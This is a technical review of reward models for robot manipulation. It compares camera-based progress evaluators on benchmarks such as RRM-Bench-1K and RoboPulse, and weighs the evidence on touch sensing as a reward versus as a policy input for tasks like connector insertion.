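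In tests on pushing sweets and stowing a medicine box, agreement with the human confirmations dropped after each scene change and then recovered, while the fixed classifier's agreement stayed low. Zhang and colleagues point out that agreement with confirmations is not the same as accuracy, and neither task involves a tight fit. A change of lighting does not affect an electrical test.

### Visual guidance with a human judge

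*OmniTacTune* combines several of these ideas. It uses cameras to guide the robot, touch sensing to reward contact and penalise excessive force, and a person to decide whether the task has succeeded.

From the first image, a network predicts how 32 points on the object should move during the task. Software divides the predicted path into 30 subgoals. After the grasp, the visual reward is the share of subgoals reached, plus partial credit for the next one. A robot that has reached 24 subgoals and is halfway to the 25th gets 24/30 + 0.5/30, or about 0.82. The full reward, apart from the safety penalty, is

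(reaching + 0.5 × grasp contact + 2 × visual path) / 3.5

Visual progress accounts for four sevenths of the maximum and touch for one seventh. Excessive force incurs a safety penalty and ends the attempt. When the task succeeds, the operator gives a final reward of 1.

The learned policy makes small corrections to an existing visual policy. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, after 40 to 80 minutes of training per task. The vision-only method also learned corrections, but without touch.

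| Task | Original visual policy | Vision-only corrections | OmniTacTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in a hole | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Charger in a power strip | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Opening a bottle cap | 5% | 40% | 90% |
| Levering open a box | 5% | 20% | 85% |

The charger task is demanding, with prongs about 1.5 mm thick and slots about 2 mm wide. The peg task is much easier, with a tolerance of 5 mm. Touch was also an input to the policy, so the table doesn't show how much it helped as a reward and how much as an input. Touch also doesn't explain the whole gain. A variant with touch but without the preparatory training of the tactile network and the critic averaged 52.5%, compared with 37.5% for vision alone and 93.75% for the full method.

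In an ablation on the peg task, removing any component of the reward slowed learning and lowered the final success rate. This supports the mixed design, at least for a loose peg. Because a person marks success, a high visual score alone can't make a failed insertion count as a success, but that person has to stay with the robot throughout training.

### Tasks without a test

A direct test may be hard to set up, even for electrical connectors. Schoettler and colleagues could automatically detect a connection only for the USB plug, so the other two connectors had no electrical reward. Each new part may need its own wiring, depth threshold or force limit.

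A camera is the obvious instrument for checking the orientation of an object turned in the hand, because success doesn't close a circuit or bring the object to a depth that could be measured instead. Holding the object still for a few seconds would test only the grip.

A final test also gives little help in a long task. Suppose an assembly has four steps and an untrained policy completes each with a probability of 50%. Only about 6% of attempts (0.5⁴) earn a reward, and the rest don't show which step went wrong. Luo and colleagues avoided this by training a separate policy and classifier for each step of the motherboard assembly and joining them with scripted movements. That works when a task divides neatly into steps with recognisable ends. But the robot still needs guidance within each step, and a direct signal that covers only one event stops providing guidance early, as the handcrafted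 grasp reward did in TaRL's nut-threading test.

*Human guided online reward adaptation* presents ARHI, which starts from a pretrained reward model and uses occasional human interventions to recalibrate the model's frequent scores during training. But frequent rewards can also hinder learning. Schoettler and colleagues found that, with the distance reward, learning alone progressed faster at first but had more trouble completing the insertion, possibly because the detailed reward gave the policy competing goals.

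Robo-Dopamine's reward formula can avoid that conflict because its progress terms can't change which policy is best. For a connector with a working electrical or tug test, an engineer could replace the formula's camera-based success term with the test result and leave the visual progress terms unchanged.

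## Is the information missing from the image, or has the model not learned to read it?

A video model might give an unlatched plug a score of 0.95 for two reasons. The images may look the same whether or not the latch has closed, so they lack the information the model needs. Or they may show a gap at the rim that the model has not learned to detect.

If the information is missing from the image, more video of the same kind won't help, but a touch or force reading should. People watching the same video will also misjudge the plug. If the model hasn't learned to read the image, people should judge the plug correctly where the model fails, and better training should let the model match them.

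An improvement from adding touch doesn't show whether the information was missing from the image, because touch may only make obvious something that a better-trained model could have seen. Comparing the model with human viewers is therefore more informative. In an intermediate case, another camera shows the gap, but the model doesn't receive that camera's images.

### A benchmark with labelled camera views

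Along with their survey of reward models, Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. Up to three cameras filmed each execution. Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task, and software turned these marks into a progress score. The score falls when the robot undoes earlier progress, so a robot that shelves two books and then knocks the shelf over goes back to zero.

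The annotators also labelled each video by whether its camera showed enough to judge the task. They rated 715 videos sufficient, 374 partial and 28 insufficient. Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, each isolate one way for a score to go wrong:

- **Action without effect.** The robot makes the right movement but achieves nothing, for instance by wiping a table with an empty gripper.
- **Broken constraints.** The robot handles an object competently but chooses the wrong object, destination or order.
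- **Lost achievements.** The robot meets a condition and later undoes it.
- **Reduced visibility.** A camera misses evidence needed to judge the task, and in most cases another camera filmed the same execution with a sufficient view.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on these videos: 19 specialised models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one model that returns probabilities for fixed answers. The main test takes one frame per second and checks whether each evaluator correctly identifies rises and falls in progress. Only 9.8% of the 17,381 changes are falls, so a program that always answers "rising" would be right 90% of the time.

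Macro-F1 corrects for this imbalance. For falls, precision is the share of predicted falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Robometer's precision for falls was 0.181 and its recall 0.263, which gives an F1 of 0.214. Its F1 for rises was 0.893, so its Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, was 0.554. A program that always answers "rising" gets an F1 of 0.949 for rises and 0 for falls, so its Macro-F1 is 0.474. Nine of the 18 specialised evaluators tested with a single camera scored below that.

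### When the camera shows less

To measure the effect of missing visual evidence, Liang and colleagues paired 347 reduced-view videos with videos of the same executions from a sufficient view. Only the camera differed within each pair, and the correct answers were the same. Macro-F1 was lower on the reduced-view videos for 24 of the 26 evaluators.

| Evaluator | Sufficient view | Reduced view | Change |
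|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 | −0.055 |
| RynnValue-8B (predicts the seconds remaining) | 0.570 | 0.441 | −0.129 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B (preview version) | 0.514 | 0.452 | −0.062 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (general-purpose) | 0.618 | 0.557 | −0.061 |
| SOLE-R1-8B (reasons in words before scoring) | 0.494 | 0.498 | +0.004 |

Missing information causes some errors. In one successful run, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faced the drawer front and never showed the opener going in.

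But the camera accounts for a fairly small part of the error. Robometer's score dropped by 0.055 when the view got worse, but even with a sufficient view it was 0.418 short of perfect. Some of that shortfall comes from how the benchmark builds its labels. About half of the falls in the labels mark the end of a failed attempt, when the software withdraws credit it had granted provisionally. A careful viewer who never gave the attempt credit would miss both the rise and the fall.

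Extra cameras helped several evaluators. The Macro-F1 of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B rose from 0.483 to 0.569 when it also received the other cameras' images. This gain overstates the value of the added views, because the model has three camera inputs and the single-camera test filled all of them with the same image. On videos from three cameras, however, Robo-Dopamine models did better with a reduced view in the main input and the other views in the remaining inputs than with a sufficient view alone. The other cameras evidently supplied information missing from the main view.

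GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, has no fixed camera inputs. On 205 clips filmed by three synchronised cameras, its Macro-F1 rose from 0.635 with the main camera to 0.727 with all three. Using all three views together also beat a majority vote over three separate single-camera judgements by 0.048. The model still gained 0.086 on clips where each view was sufficient by itself. Extra views can therefore help a model even when one image already contains the necessary information, and touch data could help in the same way.

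### Scores without evidence

No evaluator in Liang and colleagues' study could report that it lacked the evidence to judge. They examined 22 videos in which the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. When comparing pairs of frames from these videos, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported progress in 55% to 99% of cases.

This result reflects the questions more than the models. The prompt for comparing two frames allowed only +1 or −1 as an answer. When the same models received the whole video and could score each frame from 0 to 100, their scores stayed nearly constant. Constant scores are sensible when the view shows no evidence of progress, but the benchmark counts them as errors because the task was advancing out of sight. A prompt that allowed "cannot tell" would show whether the models recognise a useless view.

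According to Liang and colleagues, the closest existing option is ProgressLM, a progress model that can output "unanswerable" when the video doesn't match its reference demonstration. This is different from a camera missing the decisive event.

### Errors in plain view

The best evidence that models misread visible information comes from comparing evaluators on the same videos. Liang and colleagues took 34 failed executions from the suites on missing effects and broken constraints. For each evaluator, they counted how many of these failures scored at least as high as the evaluator's median score for completed executions of the same task. About half of the completed executions reach that median, so an evaluator that couldn't distinguish success from failure would score about half of the failures that high too.

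Flora-Rewarder, a specialised model with 27 billion parameters, gave this much credit to 3% of the failures, GPT-6.1 Sol to 6%, and Robometer to 9%. But VLAC-Cut, a model trained on annotated failures and recoveries, gave it to 50%, the original 3B version of Robo-Dopamine to 56%, and VLAC-8B, another progress model, to 72%. The videos must have shown the failures, since some evaluators rejected nearly all of them. VLAC-Cut and Robo-Dopamine did no better than chance on the same videos, though Robo-Dopamine was at a disadvantage with only one camera.

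The general-purpose models also noticed drops far more often than objects placed in the wrong container. When they compared pairs of frames, they detected between 4% and 35% of the setbacks caused by a wrong placement, hardly more than the rate at which they reported setbacks in general. In one video, a robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave it the maximum score. The wrong basket is usually large enough to see, but the model has to compare it with the instruction, and a competent release looks like success.

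Liang and colleagues also varied the instruction while keeping the video the same. They chose moments when the robot had finished a smaller task, such as placing one object, but not the full task. A good evaluator should give a higher progress score for the smaller task. General-purpose models that received the whole video did so in 68% to 90% of comparisons, but the Robo-Dopamine models did so in only 29% to 38%. Touch data would hardly help with this error, because both scores describe the same physical state.

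Performance also depends on which frames the model sees and in what order. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, had a Macro-F1 of 0.528 with GVL's shuffled frames, 0.564 with frames in order, and 0.621 with only the two frames to be compared. Model size made little difference within each family of specialised models, where the larger version's Macro-F1 was between 0.007 lower and 0.027 higher.

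Models were much better at judging finished attempts. In 28 tasks whose executions ended at different levels of completion, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the most complete execution the highest score in 85% of cases, compared with 44% for a random choice. The 10% of executions with the highest final Robometer scores had all succeeded, whereas a random selection would have contained 47% successes. These scores may be accurate enough for filtering recordings.

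### Information lost between the image and the score

Sometimes a model picks up the relevant information but loses it when it produces a single number. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained REMORA, a model that assigns a probability to each of 201 possible progress values. Similar-looking frames can belong to different stages of a task, so the probabilities may have two peaks, for example at 0.3 and 0.8.

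One way to turn the model's probabilities into a score is to take the median. Another is to pick the peak closest to the previous estimate, so that a score near 0.3 doesn't jump to 0.8 without good reason. On a task in which a robot scanned and stored medicine bottles, the second method reduced the average error from 0.060 to 0.033 using the same images and trained network. On a parcel task, where only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake, the median did slightly better.

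Earlier frames can also resolve ambiguities that a single frame can't. On the parcel task, Wang and colleagues gave a version of the model four sets of images, either from the last tenth of a second or spread over three seconds. The longer span reduced the average error from 0.0149 to 0.0114. A parcel that the robot has already turned over may look much like one that arrived the right way up, and earlier frames show which it is. These tasks don't involve tight fits, and the marked mistakes include empty grasps and dropped objects, which are fairly easy to see. The study therefore shows that a better readout and a longer memory can help, but it doesn't show that either would reveal an unlatched plug.

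### A clock with a perfect score

Many of these errors don't show up in value-order correlation (VOC), the usual measure of progress estimators. Liang and colleagues included a control that ignores the video and outputs the fraction of time elapsed. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than any evaluator's, but it never detected a fall and gave every execution the same final score.

VOC can penalise a correct model. Suppose a robot's true progress over five frames is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0, because it drops an object in the fourth frame and then recovers. A model that outputs exactly these values ranks the frames 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. Its VOC is 1 − 6 × 6 / (5 × 24) = 0.7, while the clock gets 1. Wang and colleagues object to VOC for this reason and instead correlate a model's outputs with labels that fall during mistakes, which in this example gives the correct model 1 and the clock 0.7.

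The results on RRM-Bench-1K show how misleading VOC can be. RoboReward, the reward model of Lee and colleagues, had a VOC of 0.807, but its F1 for falls was 0.072, the lowest of all the specialised evaluators. Its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. When the robot knocked over the bookshelf, the original Robo-Dopamine 3B model gave a sharply lower score, although the model's VOC was only 0.324. PRIMO-R1, a video-reasoning model with a VOC of 0.828, ended with a higher score than before the shelf fell.

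For 17 of the 27 evaluators, scores correlated better with elapsed time than with the true task state in most of the 131 executions where the robot lost progress or didn't finish. This happened in 75% of these executions for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the typical difference between the two correlations was small, at no more than 0.05 for any evaluator. The averaged score that a model learns for an ambiguous image also tends to rise with time, so a closer match to elapsed time doesn't prove that the model misread the image.

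### Two very different scores for Robo-Dopamine

Tan and colleagues reported an average VOC of 0.953 for Robo-Dopamine over seven datasets, but Liang and colleagues measured 0.324 for the 3B version and 0.389 for the 8B version. The newer 2.0 previews reached 0.598 and 0.605.

Much of the difference probably comes from the inputs. Liang and colleagues gave the model the same camera image in all three camera inputs and a blank goal image. The documentation for the 2.0 previews describes this setup, but the documentation for the original models shows three different views and a real goal image. This difference may partly explain why the newer versions did better.

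VOC also depends on the recordings used. RRM-Bench-1K computes it on successful executions by learned policies, which may include failed tries and recoveries. A model that correctly lowers its score during a failed try gets a lower VOC. Liang and colleagues also use the Robometer paper's version of VOC, which penalises a score that rises in uneven jumps.

The original model therefore scored 0.953 with inputs close to those it was designed for, and scored lower when much of that input was missing.

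### How small is a small step?

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested fine distinctions more directly. Its benchmark, RoboPulse, contains 1,800 pairs of moments from 816 tasks. A model sees two moments from the same recording and decides whether the second is closer to the goal or further from it. Random guessing is right half the time. The table shows the share of correct answers by step size.

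| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GVL | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| VLAC | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The general-purpose models, both from late 2025, performed close to chance on small steps, while Robo-Dopamine was right 80% of the time. Most of these image pairs evidently contained enough information for a model trained on suitable data to judge them correctly.

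Robo-Dopamine had some advantages, though. Each model was given the inputs it was built for, so they didn't all receive the same images. RoboPulse also defines step size with Robo-Dopamine's hop formula, and several people, including Ji and Tan, worked on both projects. Robo-Dopamine's published score for small steps in recordings made with a handheld gripper is also inconsistent, at 0.87 in the main results and 0.97 in the breakdown by dataset, but it leads by a wide margin either way.

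"Small" refers to a step's share of the task, not its length in millimetres. A forward step is small if it covers up to a third of the remaining progress. If a robot carries a plug 30 cm across a table and its progress rises from 0 to 0.3, the step is small because 0.3/1 = 0.3. If the latch later closes over the last half-millimetre and progress rises from 0.95 to 1, the step is large because 0.05/0.05 = 1. The same latch step in reverse would be small, because a backward step is divided by the progress already made, which gives 0.05/1 = 0.05. The result for small steps therefore doesn't show how well a model detects half a millimetre of misalignment.

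Many of the visual cues in RoboPulse seem fairly robust to image noise. When Ji and colleagues mixed 10% random noise into the images, Robo-Dopamine's overall accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.75. An edge that shifts by a fifth of a pixel would probably be much harder to detect in such images.

RoboPulse uses only phases in which progress moves steadily in one direction. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026), by the PRM-as-a-Judge team, introduces RoboPulse++, which uses 2,244 annotated intervals to test whether models can distinguish rising from falling progress throughout an execution. According to Liang and colleagues, RoboPulse++ scoring smooths continuous outputs and omits steps near the boundaries between intervals, whereas RRM-Bench-1K scores every change without smoothing. If a latch closes at such a boundary, RoboPulse++ may omit the moment that determines whether an insertion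 succeeds.

### Contact that the benchmarks leave out

The most important limit of RRM-Bench-1K for contact-rich tasks is that its labels also come from cameras. Annotators judged each condition from the views that showed it. If no view could establish an effect, Liang and colleagues left it unresolved and excluded it from the measures of task state. This rule is reasonable for a visual benchmark, but it removes the cases in which the image lacks the information.

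Suppose a plug looks fully seated from all three cameras but has not latched. If the annotators realise they can't tell, they leave the state unresolved and it isn't scored. If they wrongly label it a success, a model that makes the same mistake gets credit. Either way, the benchmark can't record an error that only a tug on the cable would reveal.

RoboPulse has a similar gap because Ji and colleagues exclude intervals with hardly any visible change and intervals where annotators can't confidently agree on a direction. A latch that closes without visibly moving the plug would fall into the first group. Ji and colleagues do recognise that insertion is difficult for scores based on appearance. As a part enters a cavity, less of it is visible, so its resemblance to the goal image can fall while the insertion advances.

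The benchmarks therefore give good evidence that current models misread things people can see, but they don't measure how often the decisive information is missing from every image. Misreading is common in household tasks, but it may not be the main cause of error with a tight connector. The physical arguments that force and slip can be hidden from a camera also don't show that current models use everything an image does contain.

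The annotators are also not a fair measure of human ability. They could study several views frame by frame, while most evaluators received a single view at a few frames per second. And their judgements define the benchmark's correct answers, so they can't be marked wrong.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would give every judge the same executions and physically test the outcome. A robot could try to insert a plug 400 times, with about half the attempts ending just short of latching. Three cameras and two fingertip sensors would record each attempt. After the recording stops, a machine would pull on the cable with a fixed force to test the latch, and a gauge inside the socket would measure the plug's depth. No judge would see these results for the test attempts.

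The recordings should all have the same length, and the gripper should finish the same way each time. Otherwise a model could learn that the robot pauses longer after a failed insertion. The training data would be separate attempts, also labelled by the pull test.

Four comparisons would then matter:

- People judge the exact frames that the model receives, and a second group watches the full video at its original resolution.
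- A strong visual model judges the attempts both before and after training on the physical labels.
- The same trained model receives the touch readings as well, with the same training attempts and labels.
- A control version receives touch readings from the wrong attempts, to check that any improvement comes from the readings and not from a larger network.

The robot's joint positions deserve a separate test, since they may reveal half a millimetre of missing depth without touch. The most informative combinations of results would be these:

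| People watching full video | Trained visual model | Same model with touch | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | The video shows the difference, but the model has not learned to read it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Correct | The video lacks the information, or the cue is too faint to use |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | The video contains a cue that people miss |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The touch sensor misses the difference too, so a direct test is needed |

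If people succeed with the full video but fail with the model's frames, the problem is the choice of frames or their resolution. Repeating the experiment at clearances from 3 mm down to 0.1 mm would show at what clearance visual judgement starts to fail, and adding a third camera would show how much of that failure comes from the viewpoint. Another version could keep the plug's depth the same and vary only the force, for example 10 N and 20 N on a stiff seal. People and visual models should then do little better than guess, while a calibrated force sensor should distinguish the two cases.

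Existing comparisons include only parts of this design. The comparison of TaRL with ReWiND has no version of the model that receives both touch and video. ReWiND's score flattens during gear assembly, which fits either explanation because nobody tested whether people could see the remaining progress in the same images. ViTaL's tests recorded people's preferences, not whether the peg was seated.

With 400 attempts, an accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about two percentage points, compared with about seven in ViTaL's tests. That would be small enough to detect a ten-point advantage for touch and to show whether people watching the same video had the same advantage.

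## Does touch help as a reward, or mainly as an input to the policy?

A robot learning to insert a plug can use touch as an input to its policy or as part of its reward. If the policy receives touch readings, it can respond to contact as it happens, for example by moving left when the plug catches on the right-hand rim. If the reward includes touch, the learning algorithm can favour attempts with good contact, even if the policy never receives touch readings.

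Touch can help both as a reward and as an input to the policy, and neither use can replace the other. Suppose a plug catches on the left rim in half of all attempts and on the right rim in the other half, and the images look the same. A policy without touch will get its first correction wrong half the time, however good its reward is. A policy with touch can always choose correctly, and it can learn to do so from a plain success signal at the end. Suppose instead that a seal closes at 20 N and the camera can't distinguish 20 N from 10 N. A policy with touch could control its push, but a reward based only on images would score both forces the same, so it wouldn't train the policy to push harder. A reward that includes force would, and so would a leak test at the end.

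Much of the evidence for touch comes from imitation learning, which copies demonstrated actions and uses no reward. These experiments can show that touch helps a robot act, but not that it would improve a reward.

### Touch as an input

In *ContactDP*, Xing, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation policy to insert three industrial connectors with clearances of a few hundredths of a millimetre, using 100 demonstrations of each. They started with a wrist camera, then added a wrist force/torque sensor, and finally tactile sensors on the fingers.

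| Connector | Camera only | Camera and force | Camera, force and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pins | 40.0% | 89.0% | 95.8% |
| 6 pins | 65.7% | 87.4% | 97.7% |
| 15 pins | 70.4% | 93.2% | 100% |

Force accounts for most of the improvement, adding about 31 percentage points on average, and touch adds another eight. Xing and colleagues did not test touch without force, so touch alone might have achieved much of the same gain. The number of trials is also unclear. They report 50 per connector, but with 50 trials every rate would be a multiple of 2%, and only two of the nine reported rates are.

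The method used to produce the demonstrations favours policies with force input. A program that knew the socket's position lowered the plug until the vertical force passed a threshold, moved it sideways until the force dropped, and then pushed it in. A policy with force readings could learn that rule directly, while a camera-only policy had to guess when the force had changed. Still, the benefit extended to connectors that were not in the training data. On two of them, the full policy succeeded in 28.6% and 35.7% of trials, compared with 3.3% and 0% for the camera-only policy.

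Touch helped less consistently in *VT-WAM* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested policies on six real tasks with 20 trials each. On wiping a board, wiping a vase and peeling a cucumber, OmniVTLA, a policy with tactile input, had an average success rate of 33.33%, slightly below the 36.67% of π0.5, a vision-only policy. On inserting a plug, swiping a card and inserting a tube, OmniVTLA averaged 38.33% and π0.5 averaged 28.33%. The two policies differ in much more than touch, so neither gap measures what touch contributes.

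Tian and colleagues also added touch to a single vision-only model, which is a fairer comparison. When the part that chooses actions could use only the first tactile frame, success fell from 55% to 40% at vase wiping and rose only from 25% to 30% at tube insertion. When it could use the model's prediction of how the contact would develop, the rates were 70% and 50%. Five percentage points is a single trial, but the larger differences suggest that a robot needs information about how contact changes over time.

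A policy may also ignore the touch readings it receives. Contact takes up a short part of most recordings, while camera images are informative in nearly every frame, so a network can fit the demonstrations fairly well from images alone. To counter this, Tian and colleagues penalized the policy during training whenever it paid more attention to vision than to touch during contact. The penalty raised success from 70% to 85% at vase wiping and from 50% to 55% at tube insertion.

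*VTAM* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tackled the same problem by training its policy to also predict a rough measure of force, calculated from shifts in the tactile image. Without this extra training target, success at picking up and moving potato chips fell from 90% to 10%, even though the policy still received touch. When π0.5 was given tactile images as an additional camera view, its average success over three tasks went from 3.3% to 1.7%, but both rates are too close to zero to show whether touch helped.

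The format of the touch readings also matters. In *Visible Touch*, Dogan, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot's policy 12 numbers describing the contact forces, and its average success rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than that of a camera-only policy. When they instead drew the forces as arrows on the camera images, the average was 15.7 points higher than that of the camera-only policy. The two versions did not carry exactly the same information, but the result shows that when adding touch doesn't help, the cause may be the network more than the sensor.

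### Touch as a reward

For dexterous hands, *DexTaG* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the reward. People wore gloves with pressure sensors while they picked up a marker pen or a hammer, turned it in the hand, used it and put it back. A simulated robot hand then learned to reproduce these motions through reinforcement learning. Copying the recorded positions was not enough, because errors in tracking the tool could leave a fingertip hovering just off a thin handle.

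The reward therefore combines scores for following the recorded motion with two tactile terms. The contact term adds up the following value for each fingertip that touched the tool in the human recording:

exp(−50 × distance from the robot's fingertip to the tool)

With distances in metres, a fingertip touching the tool earns 1, and one 1 cm away earns about 0.61. The human touch readings determine which fingertips count, and the simulator provides the distance.

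The pattern term compares the pressure on the robot's whole hand with the pressure on the human's:

exp(−4 × difference between the two pressure maps)

Before comparing the maps, the software generally divides each one by its peak, so the term rewards a similar pattern of contact rather than a similar force. It also takes square roots, which gives faint contacts more weight, and blurs the maps to tolerate small shifts between the human hand and the robot's.

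All the policies, whatever their reward, received the robot's simulated touch readings. The table shows the share of a recorded motion that the robot followed before it strayed too far, averaged over five training runs.

| Tactile terms in the reward | Marker pen | Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and pattern | 87.5% | 76.8% |
| Contact only | 64.5% | 62.2% |
| Pattern only | 61.5% | 29.6% |
| Contact, inferred from recorded positions | 48.6% | 29.9% |
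| None | 24.7% | 27.6% |

The drop from 87.5% to 24.7% slightly overstates the benefit of a touch reward, because in the last two rows the critic (the network that predicts future reward during training) also lost access to the human pressure map. The first three rows differ only in the reward. For the marker pen, adding the pattern term to the contact term raised completion by 23 percentage points, which is good evidence that touch can help as a reward when the policy already receives it as an input.

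The hammer results are less certain. In one of the five runs with both tactile terms, the policy never learned to pick up the hammer and completed about 27% of the motion. The standard deviation was 27.7 points with both terms and 31.3 with the contact term alone, so the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

This comparison took place in simulation. The real robot hand had no tactile sensors, so Yang and colleagues trained a second policy to imitate the first using a wrist depth camera and joint positions. With up to three attempts at each of 30 recorded motions, the real robot completed 15 with the hammer and 10 with the pen. It succeeded on 18% of individual hammer attempts and 12% of individual pen attempts. They did not test the real robot with a policy trained without the tactile terms, so the size of any real-world benefit is unknown. The experiment does show that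 touch can shape the training of a policy that runs without tactile input.

DexTaG's reward also needs a human recording to compare with at every moment. It measures how closely the robot's contact resembles a person's, so a good match would not prove that a latch had closed.

A tactile reward is hard to write by hand when good contact involves several goals at once. The survey *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (Nazari, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 system called Text2Touch, in which a large language model writes the reward function for rotating an object in a robot hand and refines it over several rounds. Reinforcement learning uses this reward to train a policy in simulation, where the policy has information that a real robot would lack. A second policy then learns to imitate the first using only touch and joint positions, and runs on a real hand with tactile fingertips. Text2Touch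 shows a practical way to produce tactile rewards, but its success can't be credited to the reward alone because its final policy also uses touch as an input.

TaRL's ablation with a touch-sensing policy agrees with DexTaG's result. *See to Touch* found the opposite, but its reward combined vision and touch into one score, while TaRL and DexTaG kept their tactile terms separate. *See to Touch* also trained on a real hand, whereas the other two comparisons used simulated touch.

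### When rising force means progress, and when it means a jam

An Ethernet plug meets growing resistance as its latch bends, so rising force can mean either that the insertion is going well or that the plug has jammed. *PACE* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes this ambiguity and addresses it with a policy that processes touch on two timescales.

For slow changes, the policy keeps a running average:

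new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × latest reading

At 20 readings per second, the average takes about a second to respond to a change. The policy uses it to identify what stage the contact has reached, such as cautious probing or steady insertion. To detect fast changes, the policy compares the latest reading with one from shortly before, and can use the difference to correct the next quarter of a second of planned movement. A force that climbs steadily by 4 N per second changes by only 1 N in a quarter of a second, while a collision might add 4 N in the same time.

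Across five real insertion tasks, Chen and colleagues' full policy succeeded in 90.7% of trials. The same base policy succeeded in 46.0% with touch simply added to its inputs and 10.0% without touch. Removing the fast correction from the full policy lowered success to 66.7%. Ethernet was the hardest task for the full policy, with 25 successes in 30 trials. In one insertion that they examined closely, the correction jumped when the plug hit something but did not grow during a steady, forceful push.

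Speed of change doesn't settle every case, because a plug can also jam gradually. The robot's own movement then helps to interpret the force:

| Force | Movement of the gripper | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Continues towards the port | The plug is going in against resistance |
| Rises | Stops short of the final depth | The plug has jammed or is resting on the rim |
| Rises, then drops suddenly | Advances slightly at the drop | The latch has snapped in |
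| Rises | Stops at the final depth | The plug has reached the back of the port |

As with the glass vials, these readings can mislead if the part slides between the fingers, which a camera may show more clearly than the joint positions do. A reward needs the same context as a policy, because one that simply increased with force would encourage the robot to jam the plug.

The robot still needs vision to reach the right place. Touch gives no guidance before contact, and a plug in the wrong port of a network switch feels just like one in the right port. Even during alignment, touch may not show which way to move. Xing and colleagues note that many connectors have flat surfaces with little texture, so their policy relies on the wrist camera for early alignment.

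The same contact can also produce different readings. Dogan and colleagues note that the meaning of a reading depends on the gripper's position, the stage of the task and the object in the hand. Shan and colleagues add that readings vary with the speed and direction of movement, and that vibrations can reach a sensor through a tool or held object. A sensor on the finger may therefore respond to a collision at the far end of a screwdriver.

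Touch carries some information about progress. Using only simulated tactile images, Yuan and colleagues estimated how far through a recording each image came, with a rank correlation of 0.74 over eight tasks. But their estimate, like many video-based scores, measures elapsed time, so the result doesn't show that touch could identify a stalled insertion.

### Using a touch reward on another robot

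Cameras from different manufacturers produce similar images, but tactile sensors can produce different kinds of data. Tian and colleagues' sensors record how a grid of 35 × 20 points moves in three dimensions. The DexTaG glove produces a 24 × 32 pressure map, and the sensor in Visible Touch measures the magnetic fields of nine small magnets in a soft pad. A reward model trained on data from one of these sensors can't be used directly with another. According to Nazari and colleagues, manufacturing differences can make transfer fail even between two units of the same sensor model.

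A single sensor may also change with use. Its soft surface wears down, which is why Dogan and colleagues made theirs replaceable. Its readings can also drift, and the effect on the reward depends on how. If the sensor becomes half as sensitive, the reward is unaffected, because TaRL divides each reading by the largest. But if every reading is 0.1 too high, readings that should be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.4, 0.6 and 1 after division instead of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the reward model receives a different pattern for the same contact.

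Subtracting a reading taken without contact removes a constant error of this kind. Xing and colleagues do this by subtracting the first tactile image of each attempt. The DexTaG glove needed a more elaborate correction, because curling the fingers produced pressure readings even when the hand was empty. Neither method corrects drift that develops during an attempt. If such drift occurs during training, the policy learns behavior that fits the faulty readings.

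Nazari and colleagues describe several ways to make tactile networks work across sensors. A network called T3 learned from 13 sensors and 11 tasks, which required a large mixed dataset. Other methods translate one sensor's readings into another's, but need new training for every pair of sensors. A network can also take calibration images from each new sensor as input, which requires much less data. Nazari and colleagues consider it an open question whether any of these approaches produces policies that transfer between sensors.

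Yuan and colleagues report that a video encoder with no tactile training works on images from two different tactile sensors. A simple classifier using the encoder's features distinguished loaded from unloaded contact with 90% accuracy on real images, compared with 88% using raw pixels, so the encoder added little on this test. Their robot also placed disks on a peg with the second sensor in 15 of 20 trials, but only after training on 100 new demonstrations with that sensor, not by reusing a policy trained with the first.

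Tactile data are harder to collect than video because every recording requires physical contact with a particular sensor, but the shortage is easing. Yuan and colleagues compare their policy with two others that learned from over 30,000 hours of robot data, most of it with both vision and touch. That is almost nine times as many hours as the video used to train Robo-Dopamine. One of these policies, N0-TWAM, averaged 84.5% on eight simulated tasks, but 65.4% when trained on a fifth of the data. Yuan and colleagues' policy reached 83.4% with no tactile data beyond the demonstrations for each task.

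Large tactile datasets may therefore not be essential for a task that already has good demonstrations. They could matter more for a reward model that has to judge new tasks. Such a model would also need many examples of failed contact, but the datasets in this comparison were used to train policies, and recordings made for that purpose usually show the task done correctly.

Simulation can generate failures easily, but simulated touch is much simpler than real touch. DexTaG's simulator calculates pressure from how far the hand's surface sinks into an object, at 2,000 N per metre, so a depth of 1 mm always gives 2 N. A real fingertip spreads, stretches and sticks, and its response depends on the material. DexTaG's simulated sensor also leaves out sideways force, an important sign of slip.

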